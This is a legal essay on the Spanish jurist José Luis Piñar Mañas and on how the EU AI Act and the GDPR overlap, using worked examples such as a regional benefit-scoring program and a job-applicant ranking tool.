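# José Luis Piñar Mañas on the EU AI Act and data protection

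## Piñar Mañas and his view of law and technology

José Luis Piñar Mañas is a Spanish jurist and professor of administrative law at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid. He specialises in data protection, the law governing what public bodies and companies may do with information about people. From 2002 to 2007 he directed Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD). The European Union adopted a general law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in 2016 and a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, in 2024. Many AI systems use personal data, so a company, hospital or ministry often has to obey both.

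### Public posts and private ties

According to a CV on a conference site, *Dr José Luis Piñar*, he was vice-chair of the Article 29 Working Party from 2004 to 2007, while he ran the AEPD. The data protection commissioners of the EU's member states coordinated their work there before the GDPR. He founded the Ibero-American Data Protection Network in 2003 and presided over it until 2007. He is president of the public-law section of the General Codification Commission, a body of jurists that prepares bills for Spain's Ministry of Justice. According to the CV, that section drafted the Spanish data protection law. When the AEPD launched a journal in 2026, it put him on one of the journal's boards.

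He also has private-sector ties. He is a consultant in the technology and media department of an international law firm, according to CMS's *José Luis Piñar*. A note printed with his lecture *Derecho e innovación tecnológica. Retos de presente y futuro* (2018) lists him as holder of his university's Google Chair on Privacy, Society and Innovation and vice-president of the advertising jury at Autocontrol, Spain's advertising self-regulation body. The more recent CV lists him as chair of the board of the South EU Google Data Governance Chair. He also sat on the council that advised Google on the right to be forgotten, under which people can ask a search engine to remove certain results about them. These ties do not establish his views, and in the lecture, which he gave as holder of the Google chair, he criticises behavioural advertising at some length.

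Two Spanish governments have asked him for advice on digital rights. In 2017 he joined a group of seven that included a policy director from the telecoms company Telefónica and an adviser from the campaign network European Digital Rights (Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital, *Integrantes del Grupo de Trabajo sobre Derechos Digitales de los Ciudadanos*). In 2020 he joined a second group, to help prepare a Charter of Digital Rights. ESMARTCITY (2020) reported that the government wanted the Charter to include new rights for vulnerable groups, workers and people affected by technologies such as AI.

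The government published the result the following year as the *Carta Derechos Digitales* (La Moncloa, 2021). Its section on AI includes a right to ask for human oversight and to contest automated decisions that affect a person's life or property. The Charter also reserves discretionary decisions in public administration for humans, unless a rule with adequate safeguards provides otherwise. It has no legal force and cannot be taken as Piñar Mañas's own opinion. He appears in the acknowledgements as one of twelve experts, listed separately from the coordinator and the five rapporteurs, and according to a footnote the members do not necessarily share every proposal.

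### The 2018 lecture on law and innovation

Piñar Mañas gave the lecture at CEU San Pablo's law faculty on 8 February 2018. The GDPR had been adopted but would not apply until May of that year. The European Commission proposed the AI Act more than three years after the lecture, on 21 April 2021, as Barrio Andrés (2023) notes in *Novedades en la tramitación del próximo Reglamento europeo de inteligencia artificial*. The lecture is about technology in general and mentions AI a handful of times, often alongside drones, blockchain and the internet of things.

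Piñar Mañas begins with the mobile phone. In October 2017 Spain had almost 52 million mobile lines for some 46.5 million inhabitants. He says the smartphone was no longer a telephone, because people used it to pay, check their health, keep their photographs and stay in touch with friends. He also calls it the main tool for the development of AI. He asks whether a person without one might become a second-class citizen, one of the "phoneless", and several of the rights he later proposes relate to people in that position.

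Piñar Mañas then criticizes his own profession. Economists and scientists had been studying disruptive technologies for years, while lawyers either picked out single novelties such as bitcoin and driverless cars or said with resignation that law always lags far behind. He thinks this resignation is misplaced because law has adapted to upheaval before. The French Revolution forced it to adapt to a new order and gave it a new vocabulary, the "language of rights", which was the subject of a book by his teacher Eduardo García de Enterría, a leading Spanish scholar of administrative law. He sees the speed of change today as new, along with technologies that can generate knowledge and then build on their own results.

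The comparison supports his argument less than he suggests, because the people who made the Revolution also wrote its laws. The engineers who design a recommendation system do not write the laws of the countries where it runs, and the legislators who write those laws rarely know the system as well as the engineers do.

In the lecture's most specific passage, Piñar Mañas describes how algorithms can affect identity. A company tracks what someone does online, infers her tastes and shows her music, trips and goods to match. She is comfortable with the offers and has little reason to object, but she sees less of what does not match and has fewer chances to develop a taste for it. Over the years, he argues, the algorithm may come to define from outside the personality it began by following, and the person becomes easier to control. He sees this as a threat to the right to free development of personality,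 which the Spanish Constitution counts among the foundations of political order. His complaint is broader than the usual ones about leaks or missing consent, because the harm could occur even if the user agreed to everything and her data never reached a stranger. The mechanism is plausible, but he words the claim cautiously, with "can" and "may" throughout. He cites no study that measures the effect and does not address how often it occurs.

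Piñar Mañas illustrates his concern about surveillance with the Dakar Rally of January 2018, in which the winner, Carlos Sainz, and 49 other drivers swallowed a pill containing a chip every morning so that analysts could monitor their physical condition remotely in real time. The drivers knew about the monitoring, but he worries about similar systems that watch people without their knowledge. He endorses what the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà called the right to silence the chip, meaning the right to switch off a device that transmits one's data. He adds that people who stay outside a technology should still benefit from it, at least in dealings with public authorities, and that nobody should have to become a source of data to live in a city.

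Piñar Mañas, a data protection lawyer, claims a large role for his field in the law of technology because most current innovations involve personal data, directly or indirectly, and AI in particular is impossible without data. He moves loosely here from personal data to data in general. AI works with both personal and non-personal data, as Cippitani points out in an article on data under the AI Act. A system that predicts wear in turbine blades, for example, may hold no information about anybody, and data protection law would then not apply to it, even if a wrong prediction could be dangerous.

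### Principles, ethics and self-regulation

Piñar Mañas is less definite about when law should step in than one might expect from a former regulator. Many people complain that lawyers are trying to restrict technology. He agrees that law should not hold technology back, but adds that it should not leave unscrupulous people unchecked either. He does not say where the line between the two lies. He quotes Rodotà's question about where a legal rule may legitimately intervene and offers no general test in reply, but he does offer a method for making rules that last.

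Piñar Mañas's method starts from a debate he says he keeps returning to, between the jurist Natalino Irti and the philosopher Emanuele Severino. Irti holds that law is always the principle that orders what it regulates, while Severino holds that technology is destined to become the rule to which everything else is subject. Piñar Mañas takes a position between them, arguing that laws are possible only together with social and technological reality, so lawyers and engineers have to talk. He then adds ethics to the conversation, which he calls a *trílogo*, because he thinks law alone cannot cope with what innovation brings. His examples are the ethics committees that review scientific research and the ethics advisory group of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. That group had just reported on questions such as human dignity when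 autonomy is in decline and the market's power to define what it means to be human.

In his account, ethics enters the law through principles. The newer and more specific a subject is, the more he wants lawyers to rely on general principles, because a rule written for one device may be obsolete before it is fully applied. He supports this by reading out a long passage that García de Enterría wrote in 1961 in answer to the German jurist von Kirchmann's old gibe that three correcting words from the legislator turn whole libraries into rubbish. García de Enterría replied that the works of the great jurists survived because they set out an order of principles that does not age, as the Roman jurists had been the first to do.

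A few minutes earlier, Piñar Mañas had quoted Rodotà's view that societies have moved from generally shared values to a "polytheism of values". If that is so, an engineer, a company and a parliament can all appeal to ethics and mean different things by it. He only partly raises this difficulty himself, and the closest he comes to answering it is to say that regulation must keep the person at its centre. That principle rules out some things, but it would not settle a hard case, such as a diagnostic system that serves patients better the more of their records it uses.

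Piñar Mañas would have self-regulation supply much of the detail that principles need, through codes of conduct, binding corporate rules and similar instruments. Legislators would set the essential principles and procedures, and companies and professions would adapt them to particular cases more quickly than a parliament could. He insists that a code bind those who sign up to it, because otherwise it is only a declaration with no legal effect on others. The firmest limit he sets in the lecture is that self-regulation must play no part in defining fundamental rights.

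His model is Article 24 of the GDPR, which requires the controller (whoever decides why and how to process personal data) to take technical and organisational measures suited to the risks and to be able to demonstrate that the processing complies with the law. The article does not list the measures. Piñar Mañas acknowledges that this gives supervisors and judges considerable discretion, and says that in return they owe fuller reasons for their decisions, above all when they impose penalties. This is a real difficulty for a small firm, which may learn only afterwards, from the AEPD or a court, whether it read the principle correctly.

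Piñar Mañas welcomes a new framework of digital rights, but argues that "person" is the noun and "digital" only the adjective. People therefore have rights whether or not they are online, including the right not to be digital. A 2007 Spanish statute gave citizens the right to deal with public bodies electronically, and he criticises Law 39/2015 for turning this into an obligation for companies, many professionals and public employees. He accepts that the authorities must make electronic channels available, but denies that this justifies making them the only option. He also argues for a right to internet access on equal terms, because education, free expression and even access to the courts increasingly depend on it.

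Piñar Mañas proposes "inclusion by design and by default" for people with disabilities. Designers would have to make sure from the start that an innovation excludes nobody with a disability, and choose the most inclusive solution available. He suggests an impact assessment to check this. The AI Act now requires some users of AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights, which is a broader assessment than the one he suggests.

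Piñar Mañas ends his discussion of AI itself by asking how the law will frame decision-making in legal relations and what liability rules it will need. He says these questions would take a lifetime rather than a lecture to answer, and he leaves both open.

### Later work on AI

Some of his later work is closer to the subject. From September 2021 to August 2025 he led a research project on digital identity, AI and "neurorights", the rights that some jurists propose over a person's brain data and mental integrity. Spain's science ministry funded it with €52,635. Universidad CEU San Pablo's summary of the project, *Identidad digital, derechos fundamentales y neuroderechos*, lists three books, 32 book chapters, 30 articles, and four international congresses on subjects that included the ethical regulation of AI. The summary gives no titles and does not separate his contributions from those of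 his colleagues. It describes the outcome as a legal approach based on defending fundamental rights and freedoms. Few European lawyers would object to that approach, and it is too general to resolve questions about specific articles of the AI Act.

*Dr José Luis Piñar* also lists two books he directed, *Sociedad Digital y Derecho* (2018, with Tomás de la Quadra) and *Privacidad en un mundo global* (2023). The CV names him as director of a law journal, although the library record for Wolters Kluwer's *Derecho Digital e Innovación* (2024) names Marta Tovar Torres as director. His 2023 and 2024 conference sessions on the same site covered international cooperation, data protection in practice, and the personal data of migrants, travellers and patients.

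These three sources provide little evidence of Piñar Mañas's view of the AI Act. The lecture predates the Commission's proposal by three years, the project summary does not mention the Act, and the CV lists only posts and titles. He takes no position on any of the Act's rules in these sources, and his career is not enough to infer one.

### What the two laws are for

The GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, is intended to protect natural persons when their personal data are processed and to allow the free movement of such data. It applies whatever technology is used to process the data. A clinic has to comply whether it keeps patient records in a filing cabinet or feeds them to a neural network. Its patients have rights against the controller, including access to their data, correction, objection and, in some cases, erasure.

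The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, organises its rules around the AI system. It applies mainly to providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and put it on the market or into service under their own name. It also applies to deployers, who use a system in a professional activity. *El Reglamento Europeo de IA, en resumen* (2022), by the Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital, described the draft's aim as regulating the uses of AI to limit their risks. The draft covered providers from anywhere in the world if they sold their systems in the EU or if the output was used there. The Act's approach is similar to EU regulation of lifts or toys, in which the maker checks the product against legal requirements before selling it and an authority can later order it off the market.

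The AI Act imposes heavier duties on more dangerous systems. Cotino Hueso (2024), in *Desentrañando el Reglamento de inteligencia artificial de la Unión Europea*, describes a law that bans some uses outright and otherwise concentrates on the systems it classes as high-risk. It goes beyond ordinary product regulation because it also addresses harm to fundamental rights, which safety checks on products such as lifts do not cover.

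Neither law replaces the other. The AI Act itself requires compliance with the GDPR where personal data are involved, as Cippitani notes. Cotino (2026), the same Valencia professor and by then president of the AEPD, said in a November 2025 talk that AI raises more than data protection questions, since the AI Act and a Spanish bill on AI governance are also relevant. Both laws can apply to a program that ranks job applicants. The firm that sells it is the provider and answers under the AI Act for how it built and tested the program. The employer that uses it is a deployer under the AI Act and normally a controller of the applicants' data under the GDPR. Even if the program met every requirement for its sale, the employer could break the law by running it on data it had no right to use.

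## High-risk AI and the assessment of fundamental rights

Just after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, Piñar Mañas described it in *Hacia un nuevo modelo europeo de protección de datos* as a move from managing data to using information responsibly. Spanish organisations had been used to a list of tasks: registering their files, writing a security document, putting security measures in place and drafting privacy notices. He said this formal compliance had never been enough. Under the GDPR, an organisation has to analyse the risks of what it does with data and make its own decisions about them. He did not think this was simpler than the old system, and he expected large companies and administrations to cope better than small businesses and small public bodies.

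Piñar Mañas treats the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as a sign that the law was shifting from punishment towards prevention. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry one out before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and he considers the advice of the organisation's data protection officer essential to it. He also notes that the GDPR strengthened the independent authorities while giving organisations more discretion. The text does not mention AI, but his expectation about small public bodies is relevant to the AI Act, which requires its own impact assessment, mainly from public bodies, whatever their size.

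### How a system becomes high-risk

The AI Act gives organisations less room to judge what counts as high risk. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) explains that the Act relies mainly on a closed list of cases the legislator considers dangerous. Alessandro Mantelero teaches law at the Polytechnic University of Turin and has long written on impact assessment.

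The European Commission describes several risk categories. Article 5 bans the first, a very small set of uses that carry an unacceptable risk. They include social scoring and systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour. An amendment of July 2026 extends the ban, from 2 December 2026, to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is their purpose or if they lack reasonable safeguards against it. High-risk systems are legal but subject to strict duties. Chatbots and deepfake generators have transparency duties, and most other systems have few duties or none.

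A system can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside check before sale. The EU narrowed this test in July 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package to simplify EU digital law. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

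Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

Suppose a Spanish regional government buys a program to help it assess claims for a minimum-income benefit. The program uses a claimant's income, household, work history and earlier claims to estimate how likely she is to meet the conditions. An official reads the estimate and decides the claim. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the region should first ask whether the program is an AI system and what purpose its provider has specified. An AI system has to infer how to produce its output, so a calculator that compares income with a threshold written by officials would probably fall outside the Act. If the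 program is a model trained on past claims, it does infer, and point 5(a) of Annex III applies because it covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

The company that sells the program might hope to escape through Article 6(3). An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

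- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

A program that sorts claimants' attachments into folders could qualify for the exemption, but the benefit program cannot, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR: automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. An estimate of whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit fits that definition closely. Excluding profiling from the exemption makes sense because a score can influence an official even when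 the provider calls it preparatory. An official with sixty files to review may spend less time on a claim marked "unlikely", and it would be hard to prove afterwards that the mark made no difference.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database and hand over the documentation if an authority asks. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration requirement, but the entry no longer has to include a summary of the provider's grounds. An authority can still obtain the full assessment, while a claimant or journalist who looks up the system will find the condition the provider relied on but not the argument for it. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) have a section on how human involvement affects the classification.

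### What providers and deployers must do

The company must do most of the work. Article 9 requires it to identify the risks that the program poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this process throughout the program's life. Article 10 requires the training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must also examine the data for bias. Past benefit decisions are difficult to use as training data because a program that reproduces them accurately will also reproduce officials' mistakes.

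Articles 11 and 12 require technical documentation and automatic logs of the program's operation. Article 13 requires the company to give the region instructions covering what the program can do, how accurate it is and when it may cause harm. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the company to design the program so that an official can understand its limits, resist the habit of trusting it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

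For the benefit program, the company checks all of this itself. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones can currently need an assessment by an outside body, according to the European Parliament and Council. Mantelero finds another gap in Article 9, which covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Some risks come from where people use a system. In his example, the AI in a medical screening programme works correctly, but poor diagnostic instruments supply its data, so false positives and negatives multiply. Similarly, an out-of-date regional address register could cause errors in a well-made benefit program.

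Article 26 sets the region's duties as deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and ensure that the data it enters are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the program, suspend it if it presents a risk, report serious incidents and keep the logs for at least six months. As a public authority, it must register its use of the system. It must tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If the region had commissioned the program and put it into service under its own name, it would also have the duties of a provider.

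### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

None of these high-risk duties, including the fundamental-rights impact assessment, applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and some earlier guidance still gives that date, including *Por una aplicación efectiva del artículo 27 del Reglamento de IA* (2025), a paper by the Spanish consumer federation CECU. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council cited late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

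The Act applies to systems already on the market by the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A system's market date is the date when the first unit of its type and model went on sale or into service. The regional government could therefore buy the benefit program in 2029 and, if the company had first sold that model in 2027 and left its design unchanged, have no obligations under these articles until August 2030. A private insurer with an old pricing system has no such deadline. The GDPR gives neither a grace period, and the region would have to complete a DPIA before it processed its first claim.

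### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. The European Parliament added this duty during the negotiations and wanted it to cover every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. The Commission and the governments in the Council resisted, and the final text is much narrower. It applies to public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and firms that use AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A private company that ranks job applicants with a high-risk system does not have to carry out a FRIA, even though employment is an Annex III area.

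The regional government does. Its assessment must contain six things:

- a description of the process in which it will use the program, from the application to the decision;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information from the provider;
- a description of how human oversight will work;
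- the measures it will take if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

The region may rely on an earlier FRIA in a similar case, or on an assessment by the company, but must update the information when something relevant changes. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI. There is a narrow exception for systems that an authority has urgently allowed into use, for example for public security. Mantelero considers this notification an advance on the GDPR, under which an authority usually sees a DPIA only if it requests it or a dispute arises. The Act does not require the region to publish the FRIA.

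The Parliament's version also included a detailed plan to reduce the harms, explicit attention to vulnerable groups, and six weeks in which equality bodies, consumer agencies and others could respond. The final list covers what to do if risks "materialise" but does not mention a plan to prevent them. Mantelero argues that the duty includes prevention anyway because, on his reading, a risk materialises as soon as the deployer designs a use that could harm someone. This fits the purpose of the Act, since an assessment before first use would achieve little if the region could wait for complaints. It fits the wording less well, because most readers would take a risk that materialises to be one that has come true, and a complaint procedure is mainly useful at that point.

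### What the FRIA adds to the DPIA

The region's DPIA starts from the data. The region has to describe the processing and its purpose, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate and what risks it poses to claimants' rights and freedoms, and set out measures to address those risks. It would have to ask whether it needs ten years of work history or only two, who can open the files, how long it keeps them and whether it may use information on disability at all. It would also have to consider what happens to a claimant if a record is wrong.

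Now suppose the records are correct. Seasonal farm workers have many short contracts with gaps between them, and the program has learned to treat gaps as a sign of an incomplete claim. It marks these workers "unlikely" more often than others who are just as poor. The region holds the data lawfully and securely, so the program could pass a narrow DPIA. The FRIA requires the region to name seasonal workers as an affected group and to consider their access to social assistance and protection against discrimination. The region would have to work out how a three-month delay would affect a family that cannot pay its rent, and whether the official who reads the score has the time and authority to overrule it.

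| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | GDPR, Article 35 | AI Act, Article 27 |
| Who carries it out | The controller | Public bodies and certain other deployers |
| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to be high-risk | First use of a high-risk system under Annex III, except in critical infrastructure |
| Main concern in the benefit case | The region's use of claimants' data | The effect of the program on claimants' rights |
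| When an authority must hear of it | If a high risk would remain without further measures | After every assessment, with narrow exceptions |
| Applies to the benefit program | Already | From December 2027, or by August 2030 for an older model |

The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) overlap on the description of the program, the people affected and some of the safeguards. Under the original Article 27(4), the FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of its requirements. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with a more practical rule, which lets the region refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA in its FRIA or copy parts of them. The AI Office's template has to allow for this. The region still has to add whatever the FRIA requires and the DPIA lacks.

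### Whether one assessment would be enough

During the drafting of the Act, some argued that the FRIA was superfluous. They have a good case, because Article 35 of the GDPR covers risks to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons", which is wider than data protection, and a careful DPIA would have caught the problem of the seasonal workers. A small public body with one part-time data protection officer might reasonably question having to write two documents about one program.

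Mantelero replies that a DPIA leads the assessor to justify the final decision in data protection terms, such as necessity and data minimisation, which hides the reasoning about other rights. In a FRIA, the assessor has to consider each relevant right separately, as courts and scholars have defined it. Drawing on his earlier work with Maria Samantha Esposito, he also argues that in practice assessors give rights other than data protection minimal attention in DPIAs and usually address them poorly. This second argument is more persuasive, but it shows that people carry out DPIAs badly, and the same people may carry out FRIAs badly too. With a separate document, an authority that receives a FRIA with nothing under "specific risks of harm" can at least see the omission at once.

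He also thinks the two laws treat risk differently. Under the GDPR, a high risk to people's rights is a limit that a controller may not cross unless prevailing interests justify it. Under the AI Act, providers must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, an idea taken from industries such as chemicals, where some hazard is unavoidable. Article 27 does not mention acceptability. Mantelero concludes that a deployer cannot accept a high risk to fundamental rights merely because the system is useful, although the ordinary balancing of competing rights still applies. On this view, the region could not treat wrongful refusals for a few claimants as acceptable because most claimants are paid faster.

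The assessment could also lead the region to drop the program. Matilde Carlón Ruiz, of the Complutense University of Madrid, sees the FRIA as a valuable way for public bodies to weigh whether to deploy a system at all (Carlón Ruiz, in *A Brief Compass for the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Mantelero would put that question at both the start and the end of the assessment. He takes it from a Canadian government form on which officials state whether they considered a process without automation. Article 27 does not list the question. For a benefit with four clear conditions, a plain calculator and two more officials might do the same work with less risk.

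A questionnaire alone will not produce this kind of reasoning, and Mantelero worries that the AI Office's template, which may come with an automated tool, will encourage box-ticking. His own method has three stages: describe the system and its setting, estimate the risk to each right, and choose measures and test whether they work. In January 2025 the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, issued a FRIA model along these lines, developed with him. The deployer rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately, then rates them again after choosing safeguards. A working group tried the model on a learning analytics platform, a human resources tool, a cancer imaging system and a voice assistant for older people. The trials showed that one template can work in very different fields. However, none of the four systems decides who receives a benefit, and the trials did not measure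 whether a FRIA catches harms that a good DPIA would miss.

A region that skipped the FRIA might not pay a fine. The AI Act sets no specific fine for breaches of Article 27, as Mantelero notes, and it lets each member state decide how far to fine its public bodies. He cites Spain's 2018 data protection law as an example of a country sparing the public sector from GDPR fines. Two years before that law, Piñar Mañas wrote that the GDPR left the choice to member states and that Spanish law did not provide for fines on public administrations. He expected that rule to stand until the legislator changed it, but did not say whether he approved. If penalties for neglecting the FRIA prove too weak, Mantelero suggests using the DPIA to assess the full range of fundamental rights instead. That would help little in Spain, where public bodies are not fined for a bad DPIA either.

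## Where the AI Act and the GDPR overlap

Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU data protection law applies to any personal data processed in connection with the Act, and the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR except in two places. These are Article 59, on reusing personal data in regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under an authority's supervision, and Article 4a, a new rule on sensitive data and bias. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 reform changed little else in Article 2(7). Piñar Mañas's texts of 2016 and 2018 predate the Act and do not address how the two laws relate.

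An organisation can comply with one law and still break the other, partly because the two start to apply at different times. The AI Act does not cover research and testing before a system goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The GDPR applies as soon as a developer collects the first CV to train a program that ranks job applicants. That developer could break the GDPR for three years before it had any obligations under the AI Act. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, an employer could have a lawful basis for using applicants' data, delete the data on time and write a clear privacy notice, yet still break those rules by leaving the program to a recruiter with no training in it.

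In *EU AI Act* (2026), Müge Fazlioglu, a researcher at the privacy professionals' association IAPP, finds many overlaps between the two laws, and some tension and inconsistency. For example, the logs that deployers must keep for at least six months may contain personal data, which complicates requests for access or erasure. The AI Act makes an exception to the six months where data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR makes an exception to the right to erasure where another EU law obliges the controller to keep the data. Because each exception refers to other law, an employer who receives an erasure request in the third month has to work out which rule prevails. It is probably sensible to keep the log, restrict access to it and delete it when the period ends.

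A breach of the GDPR can also have consequences under the AI Act. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU rules meant to protect fundamental rights. If the ranking program showed one applicant's medical history to another, the employer might have to report the disclosure under both laws.

### Providers, deployers and controllers

The AI Act assigns roles according to what someone does with an AI system. The GDPR distinguishes the controller, who makes the decisions about personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company can therefore keep one role under the AI Act while its GDPR role changes from task to task.

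| Activity | Role under the AI Act | Usual role under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor trains a ranking program on CVs it has collected, then sells it | Provider, from the sale | Controller |
| An employer ranks its applicants with the program | Deployer | Controller |
| The vendor hosts the program and follows the employer's instructions | Provider | Processor |
| The vendor reuses the applicants' data to improve its product | Provider | Controller for the reuse |
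| A wind farm predicts wear in its turbine blades from sensor readings | Deployer | None |

The table gives only the usual answers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addresses the building of training datasets in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Web scraping is the automated collection of data from websites. According to the draft, several organisations may take part to varying degrees, and lawyers have to analyse their roles case by case. A contract that calls the vendor a processor does not settle the vendor's role if the vendor in fact decides what to do with the data.

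The employer is responsible for a program it did not build. It has to justify its use of applicants' data and explain it to them, but the vendor knows what the model does with that data. The GDPR imposes no duties on a software company that never handles the data itself, a gap the AI Act fills. In *RGPD vs. RIA*, a study written while they were law students on placement at the Catalan data protection authority, Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión (2024) point out that deployers must use the provider's instructions when they carry out a DPIA. They also note that public bodies must submit a summary of the DPIA when they register their use of most Annex III systems. The summary becomes public, although the GDPR does not require publication.

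An employer can also become a provider without intending to. If it starts using a general office chatbot to rank applicants, it gives the system a high-risk purpose and takes over the provider's duties under Article 25. Under the amended article, the original vendor has to tell the employer about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access, unless the vendor had clearly specified that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system. Many vendors will presumably specify this in their terms. The employer's role under the GDPR stays the same, so its data protection officer may not notice the change.

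### Sensitive data and the search for bias

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special-category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or beliefs, unless an exception applies. This makes some forms of discrimination hard to detect. To check whether its program rejects Roma or disabled applicants more often, a vendor has to know which applicants are Roma or disabled. Deleting those fields does not rule out discrimination, because a model can infer the same information from postcodes or gaps in employment.

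Article 10(5) of the original AI Act therefore allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Scholars dispute how it fitted with Article 9 of the GDPR. Some read it as supplying the exception that Article 9 requires. One argument for this reading is the Act's recital 70, which, as Fazlioglu notes, refers to the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest in Article 9(2)(g). Another is Article 2(7), which would not have needed to shield Article 10(5) from the GDPR if Article 10(5) changed nothing. Others read Article 10(5) as only adding conditions, so that the provider still had to find an exception elsewhere. The wording gives this reading some support, since the conditions applied "in addition to" the GDPR.

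The Digital Omnibus replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council call bias detection and correction a substantial public interest and describe the rule as a "legal basis" that authorises the processing. Unlike articles, recitals are not binding, but this wording is strong evidence that the legislators meant to supply the exception themselves.

The GDPR also requires an ordinary lawful ground under Article 6 for any use of personal data. A provider of a high-risk system can argue that it is meeting a legal obligation, since the AI Act requires it to examine its data for bias. An employer that only uses the system cannot easily argue this, because Article 4a of the AI Act does not oblige deployers to look for bias. The employer would need another ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the applicants' interests. Public authorities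 cannot use that ground for their official tasks, so their lawful ground would have to be the task itself.

Article 4a sets strict conditions for using special-category data to detect and correct bias. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and record why it needed the special-category data. It must limit reuse, apply strong security measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The most awkward condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, this would stop an employer from passing its applicants' health data to the vendor for testing, and might stop a small vendor from hiring an outside auditor. Tests for bias against women or older applicants do not depend on Article 4a,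 because sex and age are not special-category data.

The new article covers far more organisations than the old one, extending to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The legislators give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias can keep whole groups from a service. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the bill's general aim. According to the National Law Review, they asked that sensitive data still be used only where strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" standard and applies the same safeguards to everyone. Its scope is still wide, since almost any organisation that uses AI on people can point to a bias that might harm their fundamental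 rights. Providers can already rely on the article while they prepare for the high-risk rules.

### Automated decisions and explanations

In 2018 Piñar Mañas left open how the law would treat decision-making by AI. The EU Court of Justice has since answered part of that question under the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

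*SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, began when a lender refused a woman credit and she asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of the method but kept the weighting secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would be responsible for a decision it could not explain, and the agency, which could explain the score, would have no duty to do so.

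The Court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. Suppose the ranking program sorts 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 30 applications. The program has in effect rejected the other 370, even if a person signs the rejection letters. The employer would struggle to argue that a human decided those cases. Its argument would be stronger if the recruiter read all 400 applications and often departed from the ranking.

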